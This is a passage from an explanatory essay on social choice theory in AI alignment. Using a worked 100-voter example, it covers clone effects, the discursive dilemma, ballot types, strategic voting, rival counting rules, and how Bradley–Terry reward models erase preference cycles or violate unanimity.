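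But the correction fails if every voter ranks R′ directly below R, as in the first calculation. R then wins all 100 votes against R′, its score rises to (65 + 40 + 75) / 3 = 60, and it overtakes W. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that people value similar options almost equally and choose between them almost at random. In a ranking, a tiny preference that everyone shares looks the same as a strong one. An organiser who collects rankings therefore cannot rely on the weights alone and may still have to merge duplicates.

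The weights can also differ sharply between near-identical options. In one example in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, an option has a weight of 0.375 until a near-copy joins the list. The original then keeps only 0.025, while the copy gets 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that options so close together should have similar weights. They instead draw a ball of fixed radius around each option and spread weight evenly over the region the balls cover. The weight at each point is split equally among the options whose balls contain it. Near-copies then get nearly equal weights, and options far away from them are almost unaffected. The user still has to choose the radius and the measure of distance.

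That choice is the main one that has to be made by judgement rather than mathematics. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, measure of distance and space of possible responses. "Answer with a warning" and "answer without a warning" differ by a few letters, so a program that compares texts might well treat them as near-duplicates, even though the difference is a large part of the dispute among the 100 voters. Schaeffer and colleagues found different ideas that scored above 0.8, so this risk is real. A safer check is to ask some voters whether they care about the difference.

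### Rules that depend on one another

An organiser might try to avoid these problems by dropping the ranking and asking people to accept or reject each rule separately. But rules can have logical connections, and then separate majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three voters judge the following statements about the medical request:

- Principle: the assistant should respect an adult's decision to take a legal risk.
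- Implication: if it should respect that decision, it may give the instructions.
- Permission: it may give the instructions.

| | Principle | Implication | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. Voter 2 thinks respecting a decision means not interfering with it, which doesn't require helping. Voter 3 wants the assistant to protect people from themselves, but agrees that the permission would follow if the principle were right. Yet majorities accept the principle, accept that it implies the permission, and reject the permission. A developer who wrote all three results into a constitution would give the model contradictory instructions.

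This problem, the discursive dilemma, became well known through legal scholarship in the 1980s, although *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) mentions versions from 1922 and 1952. In the usual example, three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether she is therefore liable. Majorities can answer yes to each of the first two questions and no to the third.

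Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, a third that combines them (such as "both are true"), and the negations of all three. No method of combining their judgements meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
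- Its result is always complete and consistent. Complete means that it accepts either each statement or its negation.
- It treats all voters equally.
- It treats all statements alike: the verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and the same pattern of support always leads to the same verdict.

The three voters show why. Two of them accept the principle, two accept the implication and two accept the negation of the permission. A method that treats all voters equally and all statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three, and either result is contradictory. The three statements can't all be true together. They can't all be false either, because in standard logic the implication is false only if the principle is right and the permission wrong, and in that case the other two statements are true.

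The last condition resembles Arrow's independence because, under both, the organiser must settle each question without looking at the others. But List and Pettit's result is a separate theorem, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) notes that the two results do not overlap.

An organiser can check in advance whether majority voting on a list of statements could produce a contradiction. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) reports Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's result that an odd number of consistent voters can never produce a contradictory majority if every minimal contradictory set of statements contains at most two statements. A contradictory set is minimal if removing any one statement makes it consistent. The medical list fails this check because the principle, the implication and the negation of the permission are contradictory together,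 but any two of them are compatible.

If a list fails, the organiser has to give up one of the conditions. She could demand more than two-thirds support for every verdict. This prevents the contradiction for the same reason it prevents a cycle among three options, but here it would leave all the questions open. Or she could let people vote only on the principle and the implication, and work out the rest from those verdicts. The assistant would then give the instructions, although two of the three voters oppose this. If she asked only about the permission, the assistant would refuse. So whoever decides which statements count as premises can decide the outcome.

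Developers already collect judgements in this piecemeal way. In OpenAI's 2025 study, participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. The *CoVal* data contain conflicts of this sort. On universal basic income, one criterion with a positive average rating was to take a clear, one-sided stance, and another was to give arguments on both sides. This may not be a true discursive dilemma, because when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so a positive average can be one person's opinion.

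### Fixed lists, merged duplicates and packages

The simplest approach is for the organiser to write a short, fixed list. Everyone can rank all of it, and she can remove duplicates before the vote. But voters can't choose anything she left out. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the responses for its study, and acknowledges that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

Letting the public add options, as the Collective Intelligence Project did in its 2023 exercise on AI risks, reduces the organisers' control over the list, but somebody still has to process the submissions. In Anthropic's public constitution project, four of the researchers transformed the public's input. For *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to apply. These filters are sensible, but people can disagree about which criteria are too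 subjective.

Merging duplicates makes a long list manageable. Hitzig and colleagues started with an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt. They used a language model and human reviewers to merge criteria that repeated an idea and to select up to four highly rated ones that were compatible with one another. The short lists predicted people's preferences about as well as the full ones. With either, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time.

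But merging can remove opinions as well as repetition. On universal basic income, it removed the request for a one-sided stance. One participant had suggested a payment that prevents starvation without covering all living costs, so that people would still look for work. In the short list, this became part of a request to discuss work incentives. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. An organiser who merges options should therefore publish the original list and record which options she combined.

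The organiser can avoid contradictions between rules by asking people to rank consistent packages of rules. In the three-voter example, each voter's set of answers would be one package. But the number of packages grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations, so somebody has to draw up a shortlist, which gives that person much of the control that a fixed list gives the organiser. Arrow's theorem also applies to packages as much as to single rules. If each of the three voters put her own package first, the result would depend on how they ranked the other two, and those rankings could form a cycle.

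### Testing a published ranking

Whichever approach an organiser takes, anyone who has the individual ballots can test how much the result depends on the list. The first test is to delete each option in turn from every ballot and count again. The second is to add a copy next to each option and count again. Here are the results for the Borda count and the 100 voters, with each copy directly below the original:

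| Change to the list | Scores of the original options | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | W 110, R 105, A 85 | W |
| Delete A | R 65, W 35 | R |
| Delete R | W 75, A 25 | W |
| Delete W | A 60, R 40 | A |
| Copy R | R 205, W 145, A 145 | R |
| Copy W | W 210, R 170, A 110 | W |
| Copy A | W 185, A 185, R 145 | W and A tie |

The published order W, R, A is fragile. If the warning (W) turned out to be unworkable, a developer who followed the published ranking would fall back on refusal (R), but a recount without W puts the plain answer (A) first.

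Real votes pass the deletion test more often than this example might suggest. Delemazure counted how often the winner stayed the same whichever losing option he removed. This happened in 78 per cent of the votes on model-written statements with the Borda count and 90 per cent with instant runoff. For the Scottish elections, the figures were 84 and 93 per cent.

The deletion test assumes that voters would have ranked the remaining options in the same order on a shorter ballot. The duplication test also assumes where they would have placed the copy, so it is worth trying one copy that everyone ranks below the original and another that half the voters rank above it. Neither test shows how voters would have ranked a rule that was never on the ballot, such as asking about the user's situation before deciding whether to answer. To find that out, the organiser would have to ask them.

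## Choosing what voters report

Once the organiser has a list of rules, she has to decide what to ask voters about them. She could ask each voter to rank all the rules, choose between two of them, vote for or against each one, or rate each one. Her decision limits what she can compute later, and in the medical example it can change which rule wins.

### Four kinds of ballot

| Each voter | The organiser can compute | She cannot tell |
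|---|---|---|
| ranks all the rules | every head-to-head result, first choices, the Borda count, instant runoff | how strongly anyone prefers one rule to another, or whether anyone finds a rule acceptable |
| chooses between two rules | an estimate of each head-to-head result, and so of the Borda order | how many voters put each rule first |
| agrees or disagrees with each rule | the share of voters who accept each rule, and which voters tend to agree with each other | how a voter orders the rules she accepts |
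| rates each rule from 0 to 10 | totals, medians and each voter's ranking, apart from ties | whether one voter's 7 means the same as another's |

Choosing between two options takes the least effort, and AI developers use this ballot often. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* covers 128,287 such comparisons. In each, a person writes a prompt, reads replies from two models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. A win scores 1 and a tie 0.5, but a loss and a joint rejection both score 0, so the scores don't show whether a reply was worse than the other or both were bad. Because people write their own prompts, the comparisons can help rank models but reveal little about how the public divides over any one answer.

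An organiser with three rules could ask each voter to compare one randomly chosen pair. This is enough for a Borda count, which needs only the head-to-head totals. But 100 voters would give only about 33 answers per pair, instead of the 100 that full rankings provide, and the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. The organiser then couldn't distinguish the 60 to 40 majority for the plain answer (A) over refusal (R) from a tie, or tell whether the public's preferences form a cycle.

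Single comparisons also leave first choices unknown, however many people take part. Suppose half the voters rank the rules R, W, A and the other half A, W, R. Every head-to-head vote is a tie, and nobody puts the warning (W) first. If half rank them W, R, A and the other half A, R, W, every vote is still a tie, but half the voters put W first. The organiser would see the same totals in both cases, so she could not run an instant runoff and would learn little about the types of voter.

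Agree-or-disagree votes, which Anthropic collected in 2023, do show whether people accept a rule at all. With the 100 voters, though, the result depends on where each person draws the line:

- If everyone accepts only their first choice, R leads with 40 votes, ahead of W with 35 and A with 25.
- If everyone accepts their first two choices, W leads with 75, ahead of R with 65 and A with 60.
- If only group 2 accepts its second choice, A leads with 60, ahead of R with 40 and W with 35.

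Each voter's ranking is the same in these cases. If the organiser thinks acceptance is what matters, the differences in the totals are real information. But if voters interpret "agree" differently, some as "this is best" and others as "I could live with this", the totals partly reflect how they read the question.

### What rankings leave out

Now suppose the 100 voters rate each rule from 0 to 10. Groups 2 and 3 give fixed ratings, while group 1 gives W either 9 or 1.

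| Rule | Group 1 (40) | Group 2 (35) | Group 3 (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 9 | 625 |
| W | 9 or 1 | 10 | 0 | 710 or 390 |
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 425 |

If group 1 considers a warning almost as good as a refusal and rates it 9, W has the highest total, with 710 points to R's 625. If group 1 considers a warning almost as bad as a plain answer and rates it 1, R wins with 625 points and W comes last with 390. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only rankings must give the same result.

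The Borda count treats every second choice as if it lay halfway between the best and worst options. If every voter rated their second choice 5, the totals would be 550 for W, 525 for R and 425 for A, five times the Borda scores. This assumption seems reasonable when the organiser knows nothing else, but it is wrong for every voter in groups 1 and 3 in the table above.

Training a model on comparisons also leaves out how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which response is better can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the wording on two. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, even if correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2.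 The theorem concerns one developer's trade-offs between prompts, so it does not settle how to combine different people's preferences.

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much each difference matters by asking five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Naming a price took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than just picking a response. Models trained on the prices predicted prices they had not seen with 56 per cent less squared error than models trained on choices alone. So the prices contained information about strength of preference that the choices lacked.

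Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a five-point scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a response rated 5 need not be five times as good as one rated 1. With several voters, however, a rich person may offer more than a poor one for an improvement that matters less to her. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences between raters by dividing each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, a measure of how widely they vary. This gives everyone's prices the same spread, but it also removes any real difference between someone who cares a great deal and someone who hardly cares at all.

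### Whether one person's points equal another's

Adding ratings treats a point from one voter as equal to a point from any other. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a utility function, which gives every option a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his main findings was that using these numbers does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem unless they can be compared between people in some way.

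Suppose each voter's numbers have their own zero and unit, as temperatures do in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying one voter's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, then does not change her preferences, so it should not change the collective ranking either. Sen proved that no method can meet both this requirement and Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities.

An organiser who sees a voter's numbers for just two options can learn only which one the voter prefers. If she rates R above W, changing the zero and unit of her scale can turn her two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying group 1's ratings by 9 and subtracting 80 turns 10 for R and 9 for W into 10 and 1. Independence requires the method to order R and W from the numbers for those two options alone. The method can therefore use only the information in the rankings, so Arrow's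 theorem applies.

With A included, the organiser can tell group 1's two possible sets of ratings apart, because no change of zero and unit turns 10, 9, 0 into 10, 1, 0. She can use this information if she gives up independence. One common method has all voters give their best option 10 and their worst 0, as the 100 voters did. But the totals then depend on which options are listed. When group 1 rates W at 9, W beats R by 710 to 625. If the organiser removes A and the voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale again, R beats W by 650 to 350, because with two options this method is a majority vote.

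Using the whole scale also implies that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. If group 2 cared twice as much about the question as the others did, the totals would not show it.

Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. He argued that even if one could measure how strongly each person prefers something, nothing would determine how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. A practical objection is that some people use the ends of any scale and others stay near the middle. Whitfill and Slocum report that their adjusted prices form a smooth distribution with a single peak, and they take this as a sign that combining raters caused no trouble. This is weak evidence, because the adjustment gives every rater the same spread, so the distribution would look much the same even if one rater cared far more than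 the rest.

People do, however, compare strengths of preference all the time. Most would agree that avoiding a serious injury matters more to the person at risk than avoiding a tedious warning matters to someone else. Refusing all such comparisons would rule out this judgement too. In a 2012 interview, Arrow himself softened his position, describing grades such as "good" and "very good" as a possibility his theorem had not included.

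Another argument for adding utilities comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues use it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). If society's preferences over risky prospects follow the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is a strong reason to add utilities in some way. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Arrow thought nobody could justify counting each person's points equally.

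An organiser could instead defend the 0-to-10 scale on the grounds that it gives voters equal power, since each gets the same range of points, just as each gets one vote in an election. This defence doesn't rely on any claim about feelings, so the organiser could no longer say that the winning rule satisfies people most.

A rough comparison can still be useful. When group 1 rates W at 9, W still wins unless group 2's points are worth about 24 per cent less than everyone else's. When group 1 rates W at 1, R still wins unless group 2's points are worth about 67 per cent more. An organiser can publish such thresholds with the totals so that readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

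### What OpenAI asked

OpenAI's collective alignment study of 2025 combined several of these ballots. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, 1,012 people made 18,384 assessments. The largest groups lived in the United States (362), Mexico (142), South Africa (136) and the Netherlands (117). Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they read four responses and did the following:

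- flagged any response they found unacceptable
- ranked the four by their own preferences, with ties allowed
- ranked them again by what would be best for the world
- said how important it was to answer the question well
- rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, where a negative number means that the model should avoid something, and could add criteria of their own.

One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Of the 14 people who assessed it, 12 gave last or joint last place to a response saying that everyone definitely should. Eight of these 12 had also flagged the response as unacceptable, which the rankings alone would not show. The rankings also depended on what people were asked to rank by. When they ranked by their own preferences, a response that listed considerations on both sides beat one that stressed personal freedom by 7 to 6, with one tie. When the same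 people ranked by what would be best for the world, the response listing both sides won by 8 to 3, with three ties. One participant's personal favourite was her last choice for the world. An organiser therefore has to decide which of these preferences to use before counting the rankings.

OpenAI used participants' rankings to test its Model Spec. It built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same four responses. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one approach to amending the Spec, a reasoning model proposed changes where disagreement was greatest, and OpenAI used the ranker to test which changes brought its rankings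 closer to the participants'.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it may seem. The participants never read the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another ranking model might interpret it differently. OpenAI had also trained its ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training. The average could mean that everyone sometimes disagrees with the Spec, or that most people nearly always agree with it while a minority often disagrees.

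In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues released the ratings as *CoVal* and used them to score responses. Each criterion that a response satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root increases a criterion's weight only slowly as more people rate it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one participant added and rated 10. The mean can also conceal conflict. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes nothing, as if everyone were indifferent to it.

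These averages assume that one person's points are comparable with another's. To make this more plausible, the study first gave participants a quiz that, among other things, asked them to spot weights that were too large for a trivial consideration, and explained any answers they got wrong. Teaching people a common scale this way probably helps, but it can't ensure that they care equally about what a 10 describes.

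Hitzig and colleagues then checked the ratings against rankings. They had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. For about three-quarters of pairs of responses, the scores from the ratings gave the same order as the crowd ranking, which is based on average positions. This is well above chance, but the two kinds of data still often give different orders. Strength of preference may be one reason, but another may be that participants rated general criteria and ranked whole responses.

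OpenAI says that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides and conflicts between values where "no single default will satisfy everyone". But its 2025 study focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement to future research, which OpenAI says could lead to several defaults for people with different values. Hitzig and colleagues argue that when preferences are split, any single score represents one particular compromise, and a model's low score may only mean that there is no stable target to match. They recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different subgroups. This advice fits the example of the 100 voters, because an organiser who published only the totals would hide that one group's opinion of W decides the winner.

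### When voters misreport

As six members of group 3 showed, voters can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their rankings. Members of group 1 can too, since their favourite, R, narrowly loses to W. Suppose some of them report R, A, W instead of R, W, A:

| Members of group 1 who report R, A, W | R | W | A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 110 | 85 | W |
| 10 | 105 | 100 | 95 | R |
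| 40 | 105 | 70 | 125 | A |

If 10 members do this, R wins and they gain. If all 40 do, A wins, which they like least. Misreporting works for between 6 and 19 members, so the group would need good information and some discipline, and the other voters would have to not respond. Once 10 members of group 1 have misreported, 11 members of group 2 could put A above W on their ballots. A would then win with 106 points, which group 2 would prefer to a refusal.

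People have known about this weakness for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his method was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who proposed the same method in the Middle Ages, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins.

Changing the method does not remove the problem, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in papers of 1973 and 1975. Suppose a method accepts every profile, always picks a single winner without using chance, and has at least three options that can win. Then either the method has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or there is some profile in which a single voter can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking. A method is called strategyproof if no voter can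 ever gain by misreporting.

The theorem covers methods that pick a winner, and an organiser might hope that publishing a full ranking would help. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, proves that in general it does not. He assumes that voters want the collective ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs as possible. Under the honest Borda count, for example, the collective ranking W, R, A differs from group 1's ranking on one pair. When 10 members misreport, the collective ranking becomes R, W, A, exactly what they wanted. Lederer shows that no method is strategyproof in this sense while also treating all voters equally and satisfying the Pareto condition, if there are

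- at least five options and an even number of voters, or
- four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

A computer found the core of the proof by showing that a very large logical formula has no solution, and a proof checker verified the whole theorem. Lederer found that suitable methods do exist with four options and three or five voters, so the theorem's conditions on the number of voters matter.

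This theorem does not apply to the medical example, which has only three rules. With three options and suitable tie-breaking, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof in Lederer's sense. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, counted over all voters and all pairs of options. If the organiser added a fourth rule, the theorem would apply to her 100 voters. Even with three options, a voter who cares only about which one comes first could have reason to misreport under the Kemeny rule, because Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

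Ratings make the problem worse in one respect, because group 1 can push W down without lifting A above it. If the group honestly rates W at 9, W beats R by 710 to 625. If ten members rate W at 0 instead, its total falls to 620 and R wins. All 40 can do the same without any risk of electing A, since R would still win with 625 points, against 425 for A and 350 for W. An organiser who sees group 1 give W very low ratings therefore can't tell whether its members really dislike warnings or just want to defeat R's main rival.

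How much this matters depends on what voters think is at stake. Participants in OpenAI's study had little reason to misreport, because their pay (up to $540 for completing 15 tasks, according to Hugging Face) did not depend on which response won, and OpenAI decided afterwards which proposals to adopt. But Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that annotators may answer strategically if they believe it will get them better outcomes. This would be more likely if a ranking directly set the behaviour of a widely used assistant and campaign groups told their supporters how to vote. An organiser can make strategic voting harder by keeping the running totals secret.

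She could also stop collecting the information that people would exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that faces many separate choices between two responses, and they ask each person only which response they prefer in each choice. If more votes for a response can never hurt it, nobody gains by misreporting, because people can't report how strong their preferences are and voting for the response they like less can never help them. This result does not contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because Wojtowicz and colleagues restrict people's preferences by assuming that each person's satisfaction is a sum over the separate choices. The method suits a model that handles many different cases better than it suits the choice of one default from R, W and A, where separate votes on each pair would produce the cycle again.

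Another strategyproof method is to draw one voter at random and follow her preferences. With the 100 voters, this would give R a 40 per cent chance, W 35 per cent and A 25 per cent. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a lottery achieves almost none of the total satisfaction possible. This happens when a few people strongly prefer one outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in their four sets of real choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. In the kidney and food choices, people mostly preferred the same things but differed in how strongly they preferred them.

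An organiser who asks only which side people prefer cannot check whether her own voters are more divided than that. She could find out by asking a separate sample of voters for ratings, after telling them that their answers will not affect the result.

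## Computing one ranking from the ballots

Suppose the organiser has collected full and honest rankings from the 100 voters and now has to count them. Six well-known methods give four different results:

| Method | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | R, W, A | independence, and sometimes Pareto |
| Instant runoff | R, W, A | independence, and sometimes Pareto |
| Borda count | W, R, A | independence |
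| Copeland | three-way tie | independence |
| Kemeny | R, W, A | independence |
| Maximal lottery | R 50%, W 20%, A 30% | a collective ranking |

### Counting positions

Plurality ranks the rules by how many voters put each one first, which is 40 for refusal (R), 35 for the warning (W) and 25 for the plain answer (A). It violates independence because if six members of group 1 move A from last place to first, R drops to 34 first choices and falls behind W, although every voter still orders R and W as before. Plurality can also violate the Pareto condition. If all 100 voters ranked the rules R, W, A, then W and A would tie with no first choices, even though everyone prefers W to A.

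Instant runoff eliminates A first because it has the fewest first choices. A's 25 votes go to R, which beats W by 65 to 35, and listing the options in reverse order of elimination gives R, W, A. If six members of group 2 swap W and A, first choices become 40 for R, 31 for A and 29 for W. W is then eliminated, its votes go to A, and A beats R by 60 to 40. The order of A and R has reversed although no voter changed their mind about those two. Like plurality, instant runoff can also fail to rank one option above another when every voter prefers it, unless the organiser breaks ties for elimination by looking at lower choices.

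Plurality and the Borda count belong to the same family. Give each option one point for a first place, none for a last place and s points for a second place. Plurality sets s at 0 and the Borda count, after rescaling, sets it at ½. The scores are:

- R: 40 + 25s
- W: 35 + 40s
- A: 25 + 35s

A comes last for every value of s, while W overtakes R once s exceeds one-third. So these two methods differ only in whether they count a second choice as worth more than a third of a first choice, and we can't tell from rankings alone which is right.

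### Counting head-to-head contests

Copeland's method ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. R beats W, W beats A and A beats R, so each wins one and all three tie. If 11 members of group 3 moved R above A, R would beat A by 51 to 49 and have two wins to W's one. R would then rank above W, although nobody had changed their order of R and W, so this method violates independence too.

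The Kemeny rule also uses the sizes of the majorities. It picks the ranking that has the most agreements with voters, counted pair by pair. For example, the ranking R, W, A agrees with 65 voters on R over W, 75 on W over A and 40 on R over A.

| Ranking | Agreements |
|---|---|
| R, W, A | 65 + 75 + 40 = 180 |
| W, A, R | 75 + 60 + 35 = 170 |
| W, R, A | 35 + 40 + 75 = 150 |
| A, R, W | 60 + 65 + 25 = 150 |
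| R, A, W | 40 + 25 + 65 = 130 |
| A, W, R | 25 + 35 + 60 = 120 |

The Kemeny rule returns R, W, A, which overrides only the smallest of the three majorities, the 60 voters outside group 1, who all prefer A to R. In a cycle of three groups like these, the smallest majority is always the one that opposes the largest group, so the rule adopts the largest group's ranking. The rule also violates independence. If six members of group 3 swap R and W, the ranking W, A, R gets 176 agreements and R, W, A gets only 174, so A moves above R even though no voter has changed their order of A and R.

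### Drawing lots

A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets probability 1. For a cycle of three groups, each with less than half the voters, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives each option a probability of one minus twice the share of voters who rank it second. Group 3 ranks R second, group 1 ranks W second and group 2 ranks A second, so R gets 0.5, W gets 0.2 and A gets 0.3.

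We can check these probabilities by comparing the lottery with each option in turn. Against R, the lottery draws W with probability 0.2 and loses by 30 votes, or draws A with probability 0.3 and wins by 20, so its average margin is −6 + 6 = 0. Against W the average is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0, and against A it is 0.2 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 0.

Halpern and colleagues point out that such a lottery records the unresolved disagreement instead of breaking the cycle at an arbitrary place. But its probabilities aren't ordinary measures of support. If five members of group 2 joined group 1, R would gain five first choices, but its probability would stay at 0.5 and A's would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

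Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where users need consistent and reliable behaviour. In the medical example, if the assistant draws afresh for every request, a person who asks three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting the instructions at least once, so the refusals protect hardly anyone.

Their alternative trains a model to play two roles. The "leader" gives the answer whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. For the 100 voters this is R, which gets 40 votes in its worst result, against A. W gets 35 in its worst, against R, and A gets 25 in its worst, against W. If the user asks for something better, the "follower" gives whatever beats the previous answer. A member of group 2, whose favourite is the warning, would first get a refusal, then the plain answer, and then the warning. This suits summaries or creative writing, where people can reject a draft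 and ask for another, but not a rule about refusing, because users could get past the refusal by asking again.

### The voting rule inside model training

Developers who tune a model on human comparisons also use a voting rule, which An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, locate in the loss function, the formula that a training program minimises. The standard formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response x a score r(x) and assumes that

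chance that a person prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Two rules with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and the higher-scoring rule's chance approaches certainty as the gap grows. The program looks for the scores that make the collected comparisons most likely. It pools everyone's answers as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

The earlier comparison with the Borda count rests on a theorem that assumes unlimited data, rivals drawn in the same way for every response, and a model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the fitted scores rank the responses in exactly the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If a response wins more often than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering its score does. So at the best fit, each response's predicted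 win rate against a random rival equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of the fitted score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score.

For the 100 voters, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.13 for W, 0.07 for R and −0.20 for A. They reproduce the average win rates but get every single contest wrong by about 17 percentage points:

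| Contest | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| R over W | 65% | 48% |
| W over A | 75% | 58% |
| A over R | 60% | 43% |

The scores can't represent the cycle, so the fit removes it. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that opinion on R and W was almost evenly divided, with a slight preference for W.

Later training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. In the standard method, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(k × score), where k measures how strongly the developer trains the model on the scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, k = 10 results in probabilities of 65 per cent for W, 33 per cent for R and 2 per cent for A. With k = 50, the probability of W rises to 97 per cent.

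The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Pásztor and colleagues show that when majority preferences form a cycle, leaving out the comparisons between one pair of options is enough to decide the winner. Without comparisons between A and R, the fitted order is R, W, A. Without those between R and W, it is W, A, R, and without those between W and A, it is A, R, W.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the votes on each comparison with a single majority label, treating the minority's votes as noise. Fitting the scores to these labels gives the Copeland order instead of the Borda order. In the example, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three get the same score. The tie looks like indifference, although a majority of 60 to 75 per cent decided each comparison.

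### When the fitted scores contradict everyone

If the model can give each response any score, this kind of training satisfies the Pareto condition, because the Borda count does. Real reward models are more constrained, because they must also score responses that nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the kind of model that Dai and Fleisig describe, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and the developer fits only the weights. They prove that with such a model, Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide family of similar methods can score y above x even when every annotator prefers x to y.

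The construction uses three kinds of response, each in two nearly identical versions. In one example, sixty annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and forty give them −1 and 0. Each annotator compares every pair of responses and reports the one that scores higher by their own weights.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
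| x | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| x′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| y | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| y′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| z | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All 100 annotators prefer z′ to z, but the fitted weights, about 0.22 and 0.09, put z above z′. The 60 prefer z′ because they like the second feature, of which it has slightly more, and the 40 because they dislike the first, of which it has slightly less. But the same weights must fit all 15 pairs. The 12 pairs that compare responses of different kinds largely determine the weights, and they make the first feature's weight positive. Because z and z′ are so similar, the comparison between them has little influence on the weights.

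This failure can happen when a developer trains a model on the public's answers and applies it to new cases, but not in a public ranking of three written rules, where each rule has its own score. Halpern and colleagues add that later work extends this result to richer models than weighted sums. They don't expect perfect unanimity to be common, but they regard ignoring it as a failure that every standard voting rule avoids.

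Ge and colleagues prove that every weighted-sum method that uses only majority results can also violate Pareto. Even the Kemeny rule can violate it if restricted to rankings that some set of weights can produce. Their alternative, a modified version of Copeland's method, considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the options that can go first in these rankings, it puts first the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place the same way.

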